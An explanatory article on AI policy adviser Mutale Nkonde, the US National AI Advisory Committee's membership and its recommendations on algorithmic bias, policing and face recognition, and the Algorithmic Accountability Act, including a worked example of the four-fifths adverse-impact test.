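# Mutale Nkonde's Advisory Work on AI Policy and the US National AI Advisory Committee

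## Who sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, and where Nkonde advised instead

Mutale Nkonde is a Zambian-born journalist and AI policy adviser who founded AI for the People, a US nonprofit that campaigns against racial bias in AI. In 2018 she left Google in New York for Data & Society, a research institute in the same city, to study how automated systems affect Black people. While there she contacted her representative in Congress, Yvette Clarke, a Democrat from Brooklyn, about software biased against Black people, including programs that sorted résumés, helped decide bail or recognized faces. According to her Data & Society profile, *Mutale Nkonde*, she was on the team that worked with Clarke's office to introduce the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that would require companies to assess the impact of their automated decision systems. During her fellowship at the institute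 she also founded the Dorothy Vaughan Tech Symposium, a series of briefings on Capitol Hill.

Nkonde started AI for the People in March 2020, according to *Mutale Nkonde*, a speaker page from the sustainability publisher Trellis. The bill came a year earlier, so the early work in Congress was Nkonde's own, although some later profiles credit it to the nonprofit. The bills she had worked on stalled in committee, and she turned to storytelling to build political will for them. According to a conference biography, *Mutale Nkonde*, the nonprofit aims to use popular culture to increase support for policies that reduce algorithmic bias. Its work has since shifted toward companies. It now concentrates on product policy, according to Trellis, and it took up shareholder activism in 2025, according to Critical Race Digital Studies' *Mutale Nkonde*.

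Nkonde is not on any of the published membership lists of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), the committee of outside experts that advises the US President and the White House on AI. The published appointments, made between 2022 and 2024, went to 40 other people, including the members of its subcommittee on policing. Nkonde's work advising TikTok, members of Congress and others was separate from the committee.

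### Bias, disparate impact and impact assessment

Algorithmic bias means that an automated system gives systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. For example, a face recognition program might confuse one Black woman with another far more often than it confuses two white men. A single mistaken match is just an error, so finding the bias requires counting the errors for each group.

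In law, a practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, an employer might set its hiring software to prefer applicants who live near the office. The rule doesn't involve race, but in a segregated city it can screen out many more Black applicants than white ones. The software may measure every commute correctly, so a system can have a disparate impact without making a technical mistake. A disparate impact is not always unlawful. Under US employment law, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it.

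An impact assessment is a documented study of whom an automated system could harm and how. A city that wants software to rank applicants for housing aid could first run it on old cases, compare error rates across groups, and write down what it will fix before ranking real applicants. In its second-year report, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2024), NAIAC welcomed a March 2024 memo from the White House budget office. The memo required AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety to pass evaluations and impact assessments before federal agencies could use them.

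### How the committee works

Congress created NAIAC through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defense authorization law. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section, the Secretary of Commerce sets up the committee, in consultation with the White House science office and several other departments, and appoints its members. The Secretary has to draw on universities, companies, federal laboratories, and nonprofit and civil society groups, "including civil rights and disability rights organizations". The Secretary makes the final choice but must consider recommendations from Congress, industry, scientific bodies and others.

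Anyone can nominate a candidate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, administers the committee and collects the nominations. In its first call, in September 2021, NIST (2021) barred registered federal lobbyists from serving in an individual capacity. NIST's later *Request for Nominations for Members to Serve on National Institute of Standards* (2025) put the committee's size at 9 to 35 members. Members serve three-year terms, and the Secretary of Commerce may let them serve two in a row. The law provides for their travel expenses but no salary.

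The statute requires the committee to "advise the President" and the White House office that coordinates federal AI work on subjects ranging from competitiveness and the workforce to accountability and legal rights. The committee must also report to the President and many congressional committees at least once every three years. The statute doesn't let it write rules, spend an agency's money or require anyone to reply. Membership of NAIAC therefore has some value as a formal channel to the White House, but it gives members no authority over what the White House does with their advice.

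Congress also required the creation of a Law Enforcement Subcommittee to study the use of AI in policing and criminal justice. Its subjects include bias (the statute's example is facial recognition), data security, police adoption of AI, and the legal standards that protect privacy, civil rights and disability rights. Under the statute, the subcommittee advises the President, but NIST's 2025 call shows that in practice this advice goes through the main committee.

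### The membership lists

The first appointments came on April 14, 2022. Axios' *Biden administration takes step forward on AI policy* (2022) called them the administration's first substantive step on AI policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed the 27 appointees with their employers, and they can be grouped roughly as follows.

| Background | Members appointed in April 2022 |
|---|---|
| Companies (12) | James Manyika (Google), Sayan Chakraborty (Workday), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Paula Goldman (Salesforce), Ashley Llorens (Microsoft), Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Liz O'Sullivan (Parity), Navrina Singh (Credo AI), Swami Sivasubramanian (Amazon Web Services), Keith Strier (NVIDIA), Reggie Townsend (SAS Institute) |
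| Universities (7) | David Danks (UC San Diego), Daniel E. Ho (Stanford), Ayanna Howard (Ohio State), Jon Kleinberg (Cornell), Ramayya Krishnan (Carnegie Mellon), Frederick Oswald (Rice), Frank Pasquale (Brooklyn Law School) |
| Nonprofits and foundations (6) | Miriam Vogel (EqualAI), Zoë Baird (Markle Foundation), Yll Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project), Susan Gonzales (AIandYou), Janet Haven (Data & Society), Trooper Sanders (Benefits Data Trust) |
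| Industry association (1) | Victoria Espinel (BSA, the software industry's trade group) |
| Unions (1) | Amanda Ballantyne (the Technology Institute of the AFL-CIO, the US union federation) |

Companies and their trade group thus held 13 of the 27 seats. Civil society held six, or seven counting the union seat, and these organizations did quite different work. EqualAI, whose president Miriam Vogel chaired the committee, works on reducing bias in AI, and AIandYou teaches the public about the technology. Benefits Data Trust helped people claim public benefits. The Special Competitive Studies Project is concerned mainly with national security and competition with China. None of the 27 members came from a long-established civil rights organization such as the NAACP or the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), even though the statute mentions civil rights groups. Janet Haven held a seat as head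 of Data & Society, where Nkonde had been a fellow some years before.

In its first-year report, NAIAC (2023) counted 26 members, the original group without Baird. By May 2024, Bajraktari, Chakraborty and Pasquale had also left, leaving 23. Four people joined that September, bringing the committee back to 27. The U.S. Department of Commerce named them as Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer then at the health data company Arcadia; Christopher Howard of Arizona State University; Angie Cooper of the think tank Heartland Forward; and Beth Cobert, a former president of the Markle Foundation. News India Times' *Aneesh Chopra appointed to National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* dates the department's press release to September 5, 2024.

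The fullest roster is NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), a copy of the official web page from January 2025. It gives term dates for 29 people, including Chakraborty and Pasquale, who had already left. Nkonde is not on it or on any of the earlier lists.

The Law Enforcement Subcommittee has its own list. Its membership was final in April 2023, according to NIST, and the same ten people appear in the May 2024 report and on the January 2025 page:

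- Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief of the Miami police
- Anthony Bak of the data analysis company Palantir
- Benji Hutchinson of Rank One Computing, a face recognition company
- Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the only person on both bodies
- Esha Bhandari of the ACLU
- Rashawn Ray of the AIR Equity Initiative
- Jane Bambauer, Jennifer Eberhardt, Farhang Heydari and Cynthia Rudin, all university professors

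Bhandari's appointment gave a national civil liberties organization a seat, though on the subcommittee rather than the main committee, which had begun work a year earlier.

### Speakers and biographies

People without a seat could also address the committee. In June 2023 it held three sessions on civil rights, with 20 speakers from groups that included the NAACP, the ACLU, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Algorithmic Justice League and Black in AI. AI for the People would have fitted in, but Nkonde was not one of the 20. Nkonde is also not among the other invited speakers NAIAC listed for the period up to April 2024, or the 21 experts thanked in the first-year report. These lists are incomplete. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's documents, includes proceedings on AI, civil society and human rights from October 2024, after the speaker list ends.

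Nkonde's own biographies also suggest that she did not sit on NAIAC. The committee had no members before April 2022, so only biographies written after that are relevant, and none of the three described here mentions it. Oxford Internet Institute's *Mutale Nkonde*, a profile for a visiting fellowship that began in October 2023, covers TikTok, two United Nations projects and testimony to Congress. The Trellis page adds a Senate forum, work for the Congressional Black Caucus and a White House roundtable. The Critical Race Digital Studies biography goes up to 2025.

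Nkonde's biographies list even single roundtables, so they would probably mention a seat on a committee that advises the President, which would outrank most of what they include. The omission therefore suggests that she did not hold one. According to Trellis, the White House roundtable was an event on equity in technology policy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists and the Kapor Foundation, so taking part in it was not the same as sitting on the committee.

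A recent appointment to the committee might not appear in any public list. The original members' terms ended in April 2025 and the subcommittee's in March 2026. Only the four newcomers have published terms that run later, to September 2027. NIST updated its page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, on July 22, 2026. It still invites nominations there but has no meetings scheduled, and it no longer publishes current members' names, asking readers to email for them instead. No record of an appointment for Nkonde, recent or earlier, has come to light.

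### Nkonde's documented advisory roles

Most of these entries rest on the biographies above.

- **2019:** Nkonde worked with Clarke's office on the introduction of the Algorithmic Accountability Act.
- **2020:** She joined TikTok's Content Advisory Council, a group of outside experts on content moderation. AI for the People joined a United Nations roundtable on AI in the same year.
- **March 2022:** She spoke in favor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act as a witness before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.
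- **2023:** She took part in an AI Insight Forum, one of nine meetings that a bipartisan group of senators held with invited experts. The UN Business and Technology Project invited AI for the People to give input.
- **2024:** She helped the Congressional Black Caucus develop its AI policy platform and took part in the White House roundtable.

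## What the committee recommended on bias and civil rights

NAIAC's first-year report, from May 2023, had 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions, grouped under trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation. Only one action, a request for more resources to investigate algorithmic discrimination, was mainly about civil rights. The government uses that term for cases where automated systems unjustifiably disadvantage people because of their race, sex, disability or another protected trait.

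The committee's main concern was access to evidence. A person rejected by a hiring program usually can't see what data it used or how often it rejects other groups. Civil rights agencies often can't either, yet federal lawyers must show a court that discrimination is plausible before they can get far with a case. NAIAC therefore asked the government to determine whether civil investigative demands would help. These are orders to hand over documents, and the Justice Department already uses them in antitrust and fraud cases.

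The committee also backed a Justice Department budget request for at least $4.45 million. The department listed one attorney in its program on civil rights and AI and had asked for 24 full-time staff, 15 of them attorneys. NAIAC suggested bringing in technologists through fellowships and temporary assignments.

Some of the other actions touched on bias. The committee wanted at least three agencies to try the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, and report within a year. It also proposed a White House technology council that would give civil rights and equity the same weight as the economy and national security. The committee left out policing, which Congress had assigned to the Law Enforcement Subcommittee.

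### Four members ask for a rights-based approach

Four members wanted the committee to go further: Janet Haven of Data & Society, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the law professor Frank Pasquale, and Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the AI company Vera. In a joint statement, *Member Perspective* (2023), they argued that NAIAC should base all its work on rights. Their model was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles the White House had published in October 2022. The report mentioned the Blueprint, but they called this "insufficient".

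They argued that AI companies had gathered so much money, data, computing capacity and talent that executive orders and agency programs would not be enough. The United States, they wrote, should put "civil and human rights over corporate concerns". They wanted Congress to pass new laws, beginning with basic data privacy protections, and called for public interest audits and impact assessments that would lead to remedies for people who had been harmed. They also criticized the report for neglecting AI in criminal justice and asked for new protections for workers whom algorithms hire, monitor or fire.

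The statement appeared in an addendum for individual members' views. Working groups had drafted the main report, which the committee presented as the consensus of all its members. The four had argued for a rights-based framework during the drafting, so its absence from the main text suggests that they did not persuade enough of their colleagues. Other members used the addendum to thank staff or stress a favorite theme. Sayan Chakraborty of Workday, a business software company, used it to call for "balanced frameworks" that would build trust while leaving room for innovation. Haven and colleagues acknowledged that members disagreed about how to govern AI and asked for more public debate so that people could judge the differences.

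### The briefings of June 2023

The committee held its civil rights briefings the following month. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists the speakers at the three sessions:

- **June 20:** Emily Chi (Asian Americans Advancing Justice), Maria Town (American Association of People with Disabilities), JudeAnne Heath (Hispanic Technology and Telecommunications Partnership), Patrice Willoughby (NAACP), Lisa Rice (National Fair Housing Alliance) and Frank Torres (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights)
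- **June 22:** Olga Akselrod (ACLU), Amalea Smirniotopoulos (NAACP Legal Defense Fund), Quinn Anex-Rios (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Tawana Petty (Algorithmic Justice League), Vinhcent Le (Greenlining Institute), Alexandra Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Hannah Sassaman (People's Tech Project) and Anna Tumadóttir (Creative Commons)
- **June 27:** Laura Montoya (LatinX in AI), Yang Cheung and Bhuva Shakti (Women in AI), Mason Grimshaw (Indigenous in AI), Arjun Subramonian (Queer in AI) and Gelyn Watkins (Black in AI)

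A separate session on June 27 heard from labor unions.

The briefings contributed to NAIAC's *Exploring the Impact of AI* (2023), which the committee published that November. It covers seven groups: women and Asian, Black, disabled, Indigenous, Latino and LGBTQ+ Americans. The committee called it a set of findings, which meant that it mostly described problems and did not formally recommend action. It still included some speakers' proposals. Chi, for example, wanted the government to ask communities how their data is used and to let people opt out of systems.

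Several of the problems NAIAC described can occur without a technical error. A company that uses zip codes to decide whom to serve can end up excluding Black customers, because lenders and landlords long kept Black families out of many neighborhoods. Tenant screening programs may count medical debt against an applicant, which puts disabled people at a disadvantage even if they can pay the rent. Some states' formulas for home care have arbitrarily cut disabled people's hours, putting them at risk of having to move to a nursing home.

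The committee cited research that predictive policing tools, which direct officers to places or people that the software rates as risky, reinforce the heavy policing of Black neighborhoods. It also described face recognition systems that perform poorly on Black people, especially darker-skinned women, and false matches that have led to wrongful arrests. Defendants may find it hard to challenge such a match because they can't examine the system. The committee added that face recognition increases surveillance of Black communities, and that better accuracy would not remove this harm.

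### Applying the NIST framework to civil rights

The committee made its most direct recommendation on civil rights in October 2023. It began as a proposal from a working group of the same four members who had written the joint statement. They drafted *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) for the committee's September meeting and marked it as the group's own opinion. The full committee then issued a recommendation with the same title, so some of the four members' ideas did become official advice.

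Organizations that use the NIST framework set their own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk they will accept. In *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), NAIAC told federal agencies to set theirs by the standard that AI must not violate civil rights. A housing agency considering tenant screening software, for instance, would look for the program and data least likely to discriminate. If even the best available product carried too much risk, the agency could decide not to use AI.

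NAIAC also wanted each agency to define algorithmic discrimination in its own field, with specific examples and advice for companies. The examples would concern loans for a bank regulator and hiring for an employment regulator. Agencies that enforce civil rights laws would then need enough technical staff to investigate. The committee suggested that they set up specialist offices of lawyers, computer scientists and social researchers, perhaps modeled on the Federal Trade Commission's Office of Technology.

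The committee's advice was narrower than what the four members had asked for in the spring. The committee relied on existing civil rights laws and a voluntary framework, and didn't ask Congress for a privacy law. It also left a lot to each agency's judgment. For example, it set no limit on how far error rates could differ between groups, so two agencies could follow the advice and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

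In the same month, the committee published a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). Existential risk here means the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The committee wrote that arguments about this risk should not distract from "existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of its benefits. It did not reject long-term concerns, and that October it also published findings on future risks, including malicious use and the destabilization of democracy.

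### Disclosure and testing in policing

The Law Enforcement Subcommittee began work in August 2023 and concentrated first on what police agencies should disclose. A 2020 executive order requires federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. Many did not comply at first. In its first-year report, NAIAC cited research in which 13 of 23 large agencies known to have significant AI uses in 2020 had published no inventory.

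The subcommittee wanted to narrow two exceptions that let agencies leave tools out of their AI use case inventories. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the 'Sensitive Law Enforcement'* (2024) covers the exception for sensitive police work. FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* reported that the subcommittee wanted a "strong presumption in favor of public disclosure". Agencies would withhold only information that could seriously undermine a current investigation or put someone in danger. Jane Bambauer, the subcommittee's chair, told FedScoop that an agency would need clearance from its chief AI officer to use the exception.

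The other proposal, NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the 'Common Commercial Products'* (2024), would narrow the inventory's exception for AI inside ordinary commercial software. The 2020 order gives word processors and map navigation as examples. Police departments buy many of their tools ready-made, so a loose reading of the exception could leave some of the systems that matter most to the public out of the inventory.

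An inventory entry shows that an agency has a tool but may reveal little about the rules for using it. In *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024), NAIAC recommended that law enforcement agencies write a policy for each AI tool that could affect people's safety or rights, and publish the policy if the tool belonged in the inventory. Residents could then compare the rules of different police agencies. The committee took up the subcommittee's drafts for a vote at its February 22, 2024 meeting (NAIAC, 2024).

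In May 2024, NAIAC made a recommendation about tracking how much police use these tools. In *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024), it asked the White House budget office, or another part of the executive branch, to require yearly public reports on each high-risk tool, with enough detail for readers to judge how widely an agency used the tool and for what.

The subcommittee also wanted states to collect footage from police body cameras in central repositories. Six members voted for the idea at the subcommittee's April 5, 2024 meeting, and three were absent (NAIAC, 2024). FedScoop reported that the repositories would have let academic researchers analyze the footage. The full committee does not seem to have adopted the proposal, since it is missing from NIST's *Archived Information* (2025), a list of NAIAC's published work as of January 21, 2025.

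The list includes a September 2024 recommendation on field testing, which began as a checklist for trying out AI tools before police adopt them fully. The committee recommended field testing because a tool may perform well in its maker's tests, which nobody may have checked independently, but badly on the street, where the cameras, lighting and people are different. According to Biometric Update's *Federal law enforcement must now conduct transparent, standardized AI field testing*, this leaves police and the public without good information on whether a tool is accurate, fair or worth its cost. Despite that headline, the recommendation did not bind any agency.

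The subcommittee ranked possible tests by how reliable they usually are. It ranked blind randomized trials highest. In such a trial, researchers could randomly choose which cases get the tool, and the people judging the results would not know which ones did. It ranked matched case studies, which compare similar cases with and without the tool, lowest. These are easier to arrange, but the cases may differ in ways the researchers have missed.

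### The disagreement over face recognition

The subcommittee's most contested work was a July 2024 draft, NAIAC's *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). It started from the view that face recognition can help police identify suspects, victims and missing people, but that current law doesn't adequately control its use. Members agreed on many safeguards. A company would have to show high accuracy across demographic groups in NIST's tests before police could buy its software, and a trained person would have to review every match. Police would tell defendants about any face recognition search in their case, even if the search had not identified them.

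On other questions the members could not agree, so they set out alternatives for the full committee.

| Question | Alternatives in the draft |
|---|---|
| Who should approve a police system? | Police only inform local government and ask for feedback; local government must approve it; the state legislature must pass a law allowing it |
| For which crimes may police use it? | Any offense for which police can make an arrest; serious offenses only |
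| How much should a match count as grounds for suspicion? | Not at all; as much as an anonymous tip; not at all unless independent field tests show consistent results in similar conditions |
| May police search private photo databases? | Yes; no; only if the company meets data security standards |

On the last question, a safeguard against bias can conflict with privacy. Several members strongly objected to searching mug shots. People the police have arrested once stay in the database and can come up as matches again, so past patterns of policing affect new investigations. A slight majority preferred private databases, which cover more of the population but can include photos companies copied from the internet without asking the people in them.

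In its draft, the subcommittee put off setting rules for surveillance, by which it meant scanning large crowds, searching across many places or tracking a person over time. Some members wanted to encourage such searches for missing children and trafficking victims. Others feared this would set a precedent for mass surveillance and lead to more cameras.

NAIAC acknowledged in the draft that some civil rights groups oppose all police use of face recognition. One such group, Fight for the Future, had written to the committee in June 2023. Its campaign director, Seeley George (2023), told members that the group wanted to ban the technology for police, other government bodies and private companies.

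The strongest argument for a ban doesn't depend on errors. Testing and human review can reduce false matches, and a rule that a match alone can't justify an arrest would protect some of the people wrongly identified. These measures don't help someone who objects to being identified at a protest at all, and a more accurate system would make that problem worse. The subcommittee answered that the benefits to investigations justify carefully limited use. It cited a survey in which 46% of Americans thought widespread police use would be a good idea and 27% thought it would be a bad one. The survey shows that a ban lacks broad support, but not whether the technology violates the rights of a minority. As of January 2025, NIST listed no committee recommendation on face recognition.

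### Did the advice change federal policy?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the White House budget office issued its memo to federal agencies in March 2024. NAIAC supported both. In its second-year report, NAIAC matched nine of its earlier proposals with parts of the order and wrote that the order and other recent actions had "fulfilled and operationalized" many of its priorities. It made a similar claim in a one-page summary of its work.

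Some of the committee's recommendations closely match the order. The committee had asked for senior officials to lead AI work in each agency, and five months later the order required agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The order also created a White House council to coordinate policy, as the committee had wanted. The advice may well have helped, but many other people were making similar proposals, and neither document cites evidence of what persuaded the White House.

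Other matches are weaker. The committee had endorsed a separate task force's plan for a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, and the order credits that task force. In December 2023 NAIAC recommended an AI Safety Institute at NIST and later marked the advice as implemented, although the Commerce Department had already announced the institute in November.

The evidence is thinnest on civil rights. The second-year report matches the order's promises on equity and workers' rights with the joint statement by Haven and the other three, which was never a committee recommendation. The White House had made similar commitments before the committee published anything, first in the Blueprint and then in a February 2023 executive order that told agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. The four members were partly asking NAIAC to adopt principles that the White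 House already held. The list of matches omits the extra money for the Justice Department and the civil investigative demands, and the one-page summary has no item specifically about civil rights.

On policing, the White House also influenced the committee. When NAIAC called for public use policies in February 2024, it cited a draft of the budget office memo that already used the categories "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI.

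### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. In April, the budget office replaced the March 2024 memo with M-25-21. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories and carry out impact assessments for high-impact uses, but the new memo dropped the requirement to assess and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

The inventory has grown since then. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* reported that the FBI's entries rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, including 27 for law enforcement. The Justice Department as a whole listed 315. The increase could come from greater use of AI, fuller disclosure or both. Critics argue that vague labels and combined entries still make it hard to tell what sensitive tools do, one of the problems the subcommittee had wanted to fix.

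NAIAC survived the revocation because Congress had created it by law. It voted on a list of ten priorities on January 28, 2025, eight days after the order ended. As of July 2026, it had no meetings scheduled.

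## What Nkonde told Congress about biased and unaccountable AI

NAIAC's main civil rights recommendation relied on a voluntary framework. Nkonde has promoted the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would legally require large companies to study how their automated decision systems affect people, try to reduce serious harms, and report to the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. Democrats introduced versions in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, but none has become law.

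### What the bill would require

U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) would cover companies that automate "critical decisions", which significantly affect a person's access to things like jobs, housing, loans, health care or education, or what those things cost. A company would also have to meet one of several size tests. The main ones are average yearly receipts above $50 million, an equity value above $250 million, or the use of identifying information about more than a million people, households or devices. The thresholds are lower for suppliers, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value, so a fairly small software firm that sold résumé filters to a national retailer could have duties of its own.

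The bill covers only organizations under the FTC's authority. beSpacific's *Algorithmic Accountability Act*, a summary of an American Bar Association article on the 2022 version, warned that this may leave out nonprofits and insurers. A for-profit hospital might have to assess a program that a nonprofit hospital could use without assessment. The bill also seems to leave out software sold only to courts, since the FTC doesn't regulate courts. Bail programs were among the systems Nkonde had first raised with Representative Yvette Clarke.

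An impact assessment would begin before release and continue while the system was in use. Among other things, the company would have to:

- describe the process the system replaces and that process's known flaws
- test how well the system works, both before and after release, and compare results by race, sex, age, disability and other traits
- record where the data came from and whether people consented to its use
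- check privacy risks, including how much data the system collects and how long the company keeps it
- check whether people receive notice and can opt out, correct errors or appeal
- identify likely serious harms, try to reduce them, and give reasons for leaving any in place

The company would send the FTC a summary before using a new system and another every year, but it could keep the full assessment private. The FTC would publish some of the information in a public database.

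Most of these duties apply only "to the extent possible", and the bill sets no limit on how far results may differ between groups. A company could also skip a comparison if it explained that the demographic data was too sensitive to collect. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section*, a summary of the earlier version, defends this flexibility on the grounds that there are no settled standards for a good assessment. This is reasonable for a new practice, but it would make it easier for a reluctant company to do very little.

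Under the 2022 version, the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the rules. The FTC would gain a technology bureau with 50 experts, plus 25 more enforcement staff. The 2025 version also provides for a technology bureau and state lawsuits, and leaves state and local laws in place, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

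### How the versions differ

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced the first version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in the Senate, and Clarke introduced it in the House. Wyden (2019) called it a "critical first step" against biased automated decisions. The bill called for two kinds of assessment of "high-risk" systems, one for automated decision systems and one for data protection. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) objected that the "high-risk" category was too broad and urged Congress to study the problem before legislating.

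The 2022 version used the list of critical decisions instead. The 2023 text has the same $50 million threshold as the 2025 bill, and later versions have kept the same basic approach.

| Version | Main features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Assessments of high-risk automated systems and of data protection | Died in committee |
| 2022 | Assessments of critical decisions, summaries for the FTC, a public registry, a new technology bureau | Died in January 2023 |
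| 2023 | Same basic approach as 2022 | Expired in January 2025 |
| 2025 | Same basic approach, with a public database | Sent to committees in both chambers |

The bill has had little Republican support. All 32 sponsors of the 2019 House version and all 31 sponsors of the current one were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) and *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025).

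### Nkonde's part in the bill

According to her witness biography, published by the U.S. Congress, Nkonde began working with Clarke in 2015. They met while Nkonde was Google's liaison to Black Girls CODE, a nonprofit that teaches girls programming. She later worked with Clarke's staff to draft the 2019 bill, according to the biography.

The Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2025) listed AI for the People among six organizations endorsing the bill's latest version and quoted Nkonde, who said it would help ensure that AI systems work as intended and comply with US law. The announcement doesn't cover who drafted the original, so the evidence for her role in drafting it comes from the witness biography.

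According to the witness biography, Nkonde also worked with Clarke's office on two other 2019 bills. The Deepfake Accountability Act dealt with realistic fake media, and the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act covered landlords' use of facial recognition. Both stalled in committee.

### A résumé filter that passes fewer Black applicants

Suppose an employer tests a résumé filter on 200 old applications from Black applicants and 200 from white applicants. The filter passes 40 of the Black applicants and 80 of the white applicants.

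- Black applicants' pass rate: 40 ÷ 200 = 20%
- White applicants' pass rate: 80 ÷ 200 = 40%
- Ratio of the two rates: 20% ÷ 40% = 0.5

Under the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a hiring practice has an adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the filter would have had to pass 64 of the Black applicants (32%), 24 more than it did.

A low ratio doesn't make the filter unlawful if the job requires its criteria. The number of applicants matters too. If the filter had passed two of ten Black applicants and four of ten white ones, the ratio would be the same, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

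An assessment before release would reveal the gap and let the employer look for its cause. The filter might favor a few colleges that past employees attended but few of the Black applicants did. The employer could remove that preference, run the same 400 résumés again, and check whether attending those colleges had ever predicted good work. Under the 2025 bill, a covered employer would have to report the gap to the FTC and try to reduce any serious harm. If applicants had not stated their race, the employer could estimate the gap from other data such as zip codes, though less accurately.

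### The federal position on disparate impact

The federal government is abandoning the legal theory behind this test. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact cases as far as possible. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, concluded that the order makes it hard for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, to act on hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. In a letter to the EEOC's chair, Representative Bobby Scott cited a September 2025 report that the agency would close workers' disparate impact complaints.

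On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further, advising the EEOC that the agency's reading of disparate impact under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, was unconstitutional. The opinion specifically criticized the 1978 guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of those guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The retreat extends beyond employment. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program recorded that the Justice Department also changed its rules for organizations that receive federal money, and that the housing department proposed rescinding some of its own rules.

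Employers can still face disparate impact lawsuits because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advised employers to keep checking their hiring practices because liability would outlast the guidelines. Former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. But workers will have less government help getting evidence. A rejected applicant knows only their own result and would need the figures for all 400, which the employer or its supplier holds.

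### The House hearing of March 2022

Nkonde testified before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on March 1, 2022, less than a month after the second version of the bill appeared. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2022) lists the bill among several under discussion, along with a proposed ban on surveillance advertising, which targets people using their personal data. PBS's *House panel explores legislation to protect online users, hold Big Tech accountable* (2022) names Nkonde as a witness.

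Nextgov's *Privacy and Child Endangerment are Major Congressional Motivators for Regulating Big Tech* (2022) reported that Nkonde called for impact assessments. Both parties saw a need for more online privacy, and surveillance advertising was one of the main subjects. Despite that agreement, the Algorithmic Accountability Act gained no Republican sponsors and expired when that Congress ended ten months later.

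### Three kinds of defect

Nkonde's fullest recorded argument comes from the AI Insight Forum of November 8, 2023, which had 16 invited participants. Schumer divided the meeting into an hour on privacy and an hour on liability, or who must pay when a product causes harm (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). The forums were closed to the public, so the written statements are the main record.

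In *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, Nkonde borrowed three categories from product liability, the law on compensation for faulty goods. A design defect is a flaw in the plan for a product, a manufacturing defect is a mistake in making it, and a marketing defect is a missing warning or poor instructions.

She began with design defects, which she wrote that the injured person has to prove in 47 states. Consumers can't see how an AI system works, so they may never learn that it has misused their data. She wanted companies to carry out impact assessments during testing, so that regulators could catch privacy problems and disparate impacts before release. She also wanted Congress to fund civil servants who could interpret the assessments, and she wanted companies to have to meet federal standards before selling a system in the United States. Her proposal went beyond the Algorithmic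 Accountability Act, which requires a report before release but not permission.

Under manufacturing, she discussed companies that collect more data than they need. She gave the example of Fog Data Science, which buys location data from people's phones and sells police subscriptions to a searchable database. She suggested that this could amount to a search without a warrant, and cited a ruling against New York's stop-and-frisk policy. That ruling concerned officers stopping people on the street, so it doesn't settle whether police may buy location data. She proposed data minimization, the rule that a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.

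On marketing, Nkonde argued that companies had trained chatbots on personal information and copyrighted work without telling the people concerned, so customers might wrongly assume they had full rights to use the product. She wanted companies to get permission for their training data.

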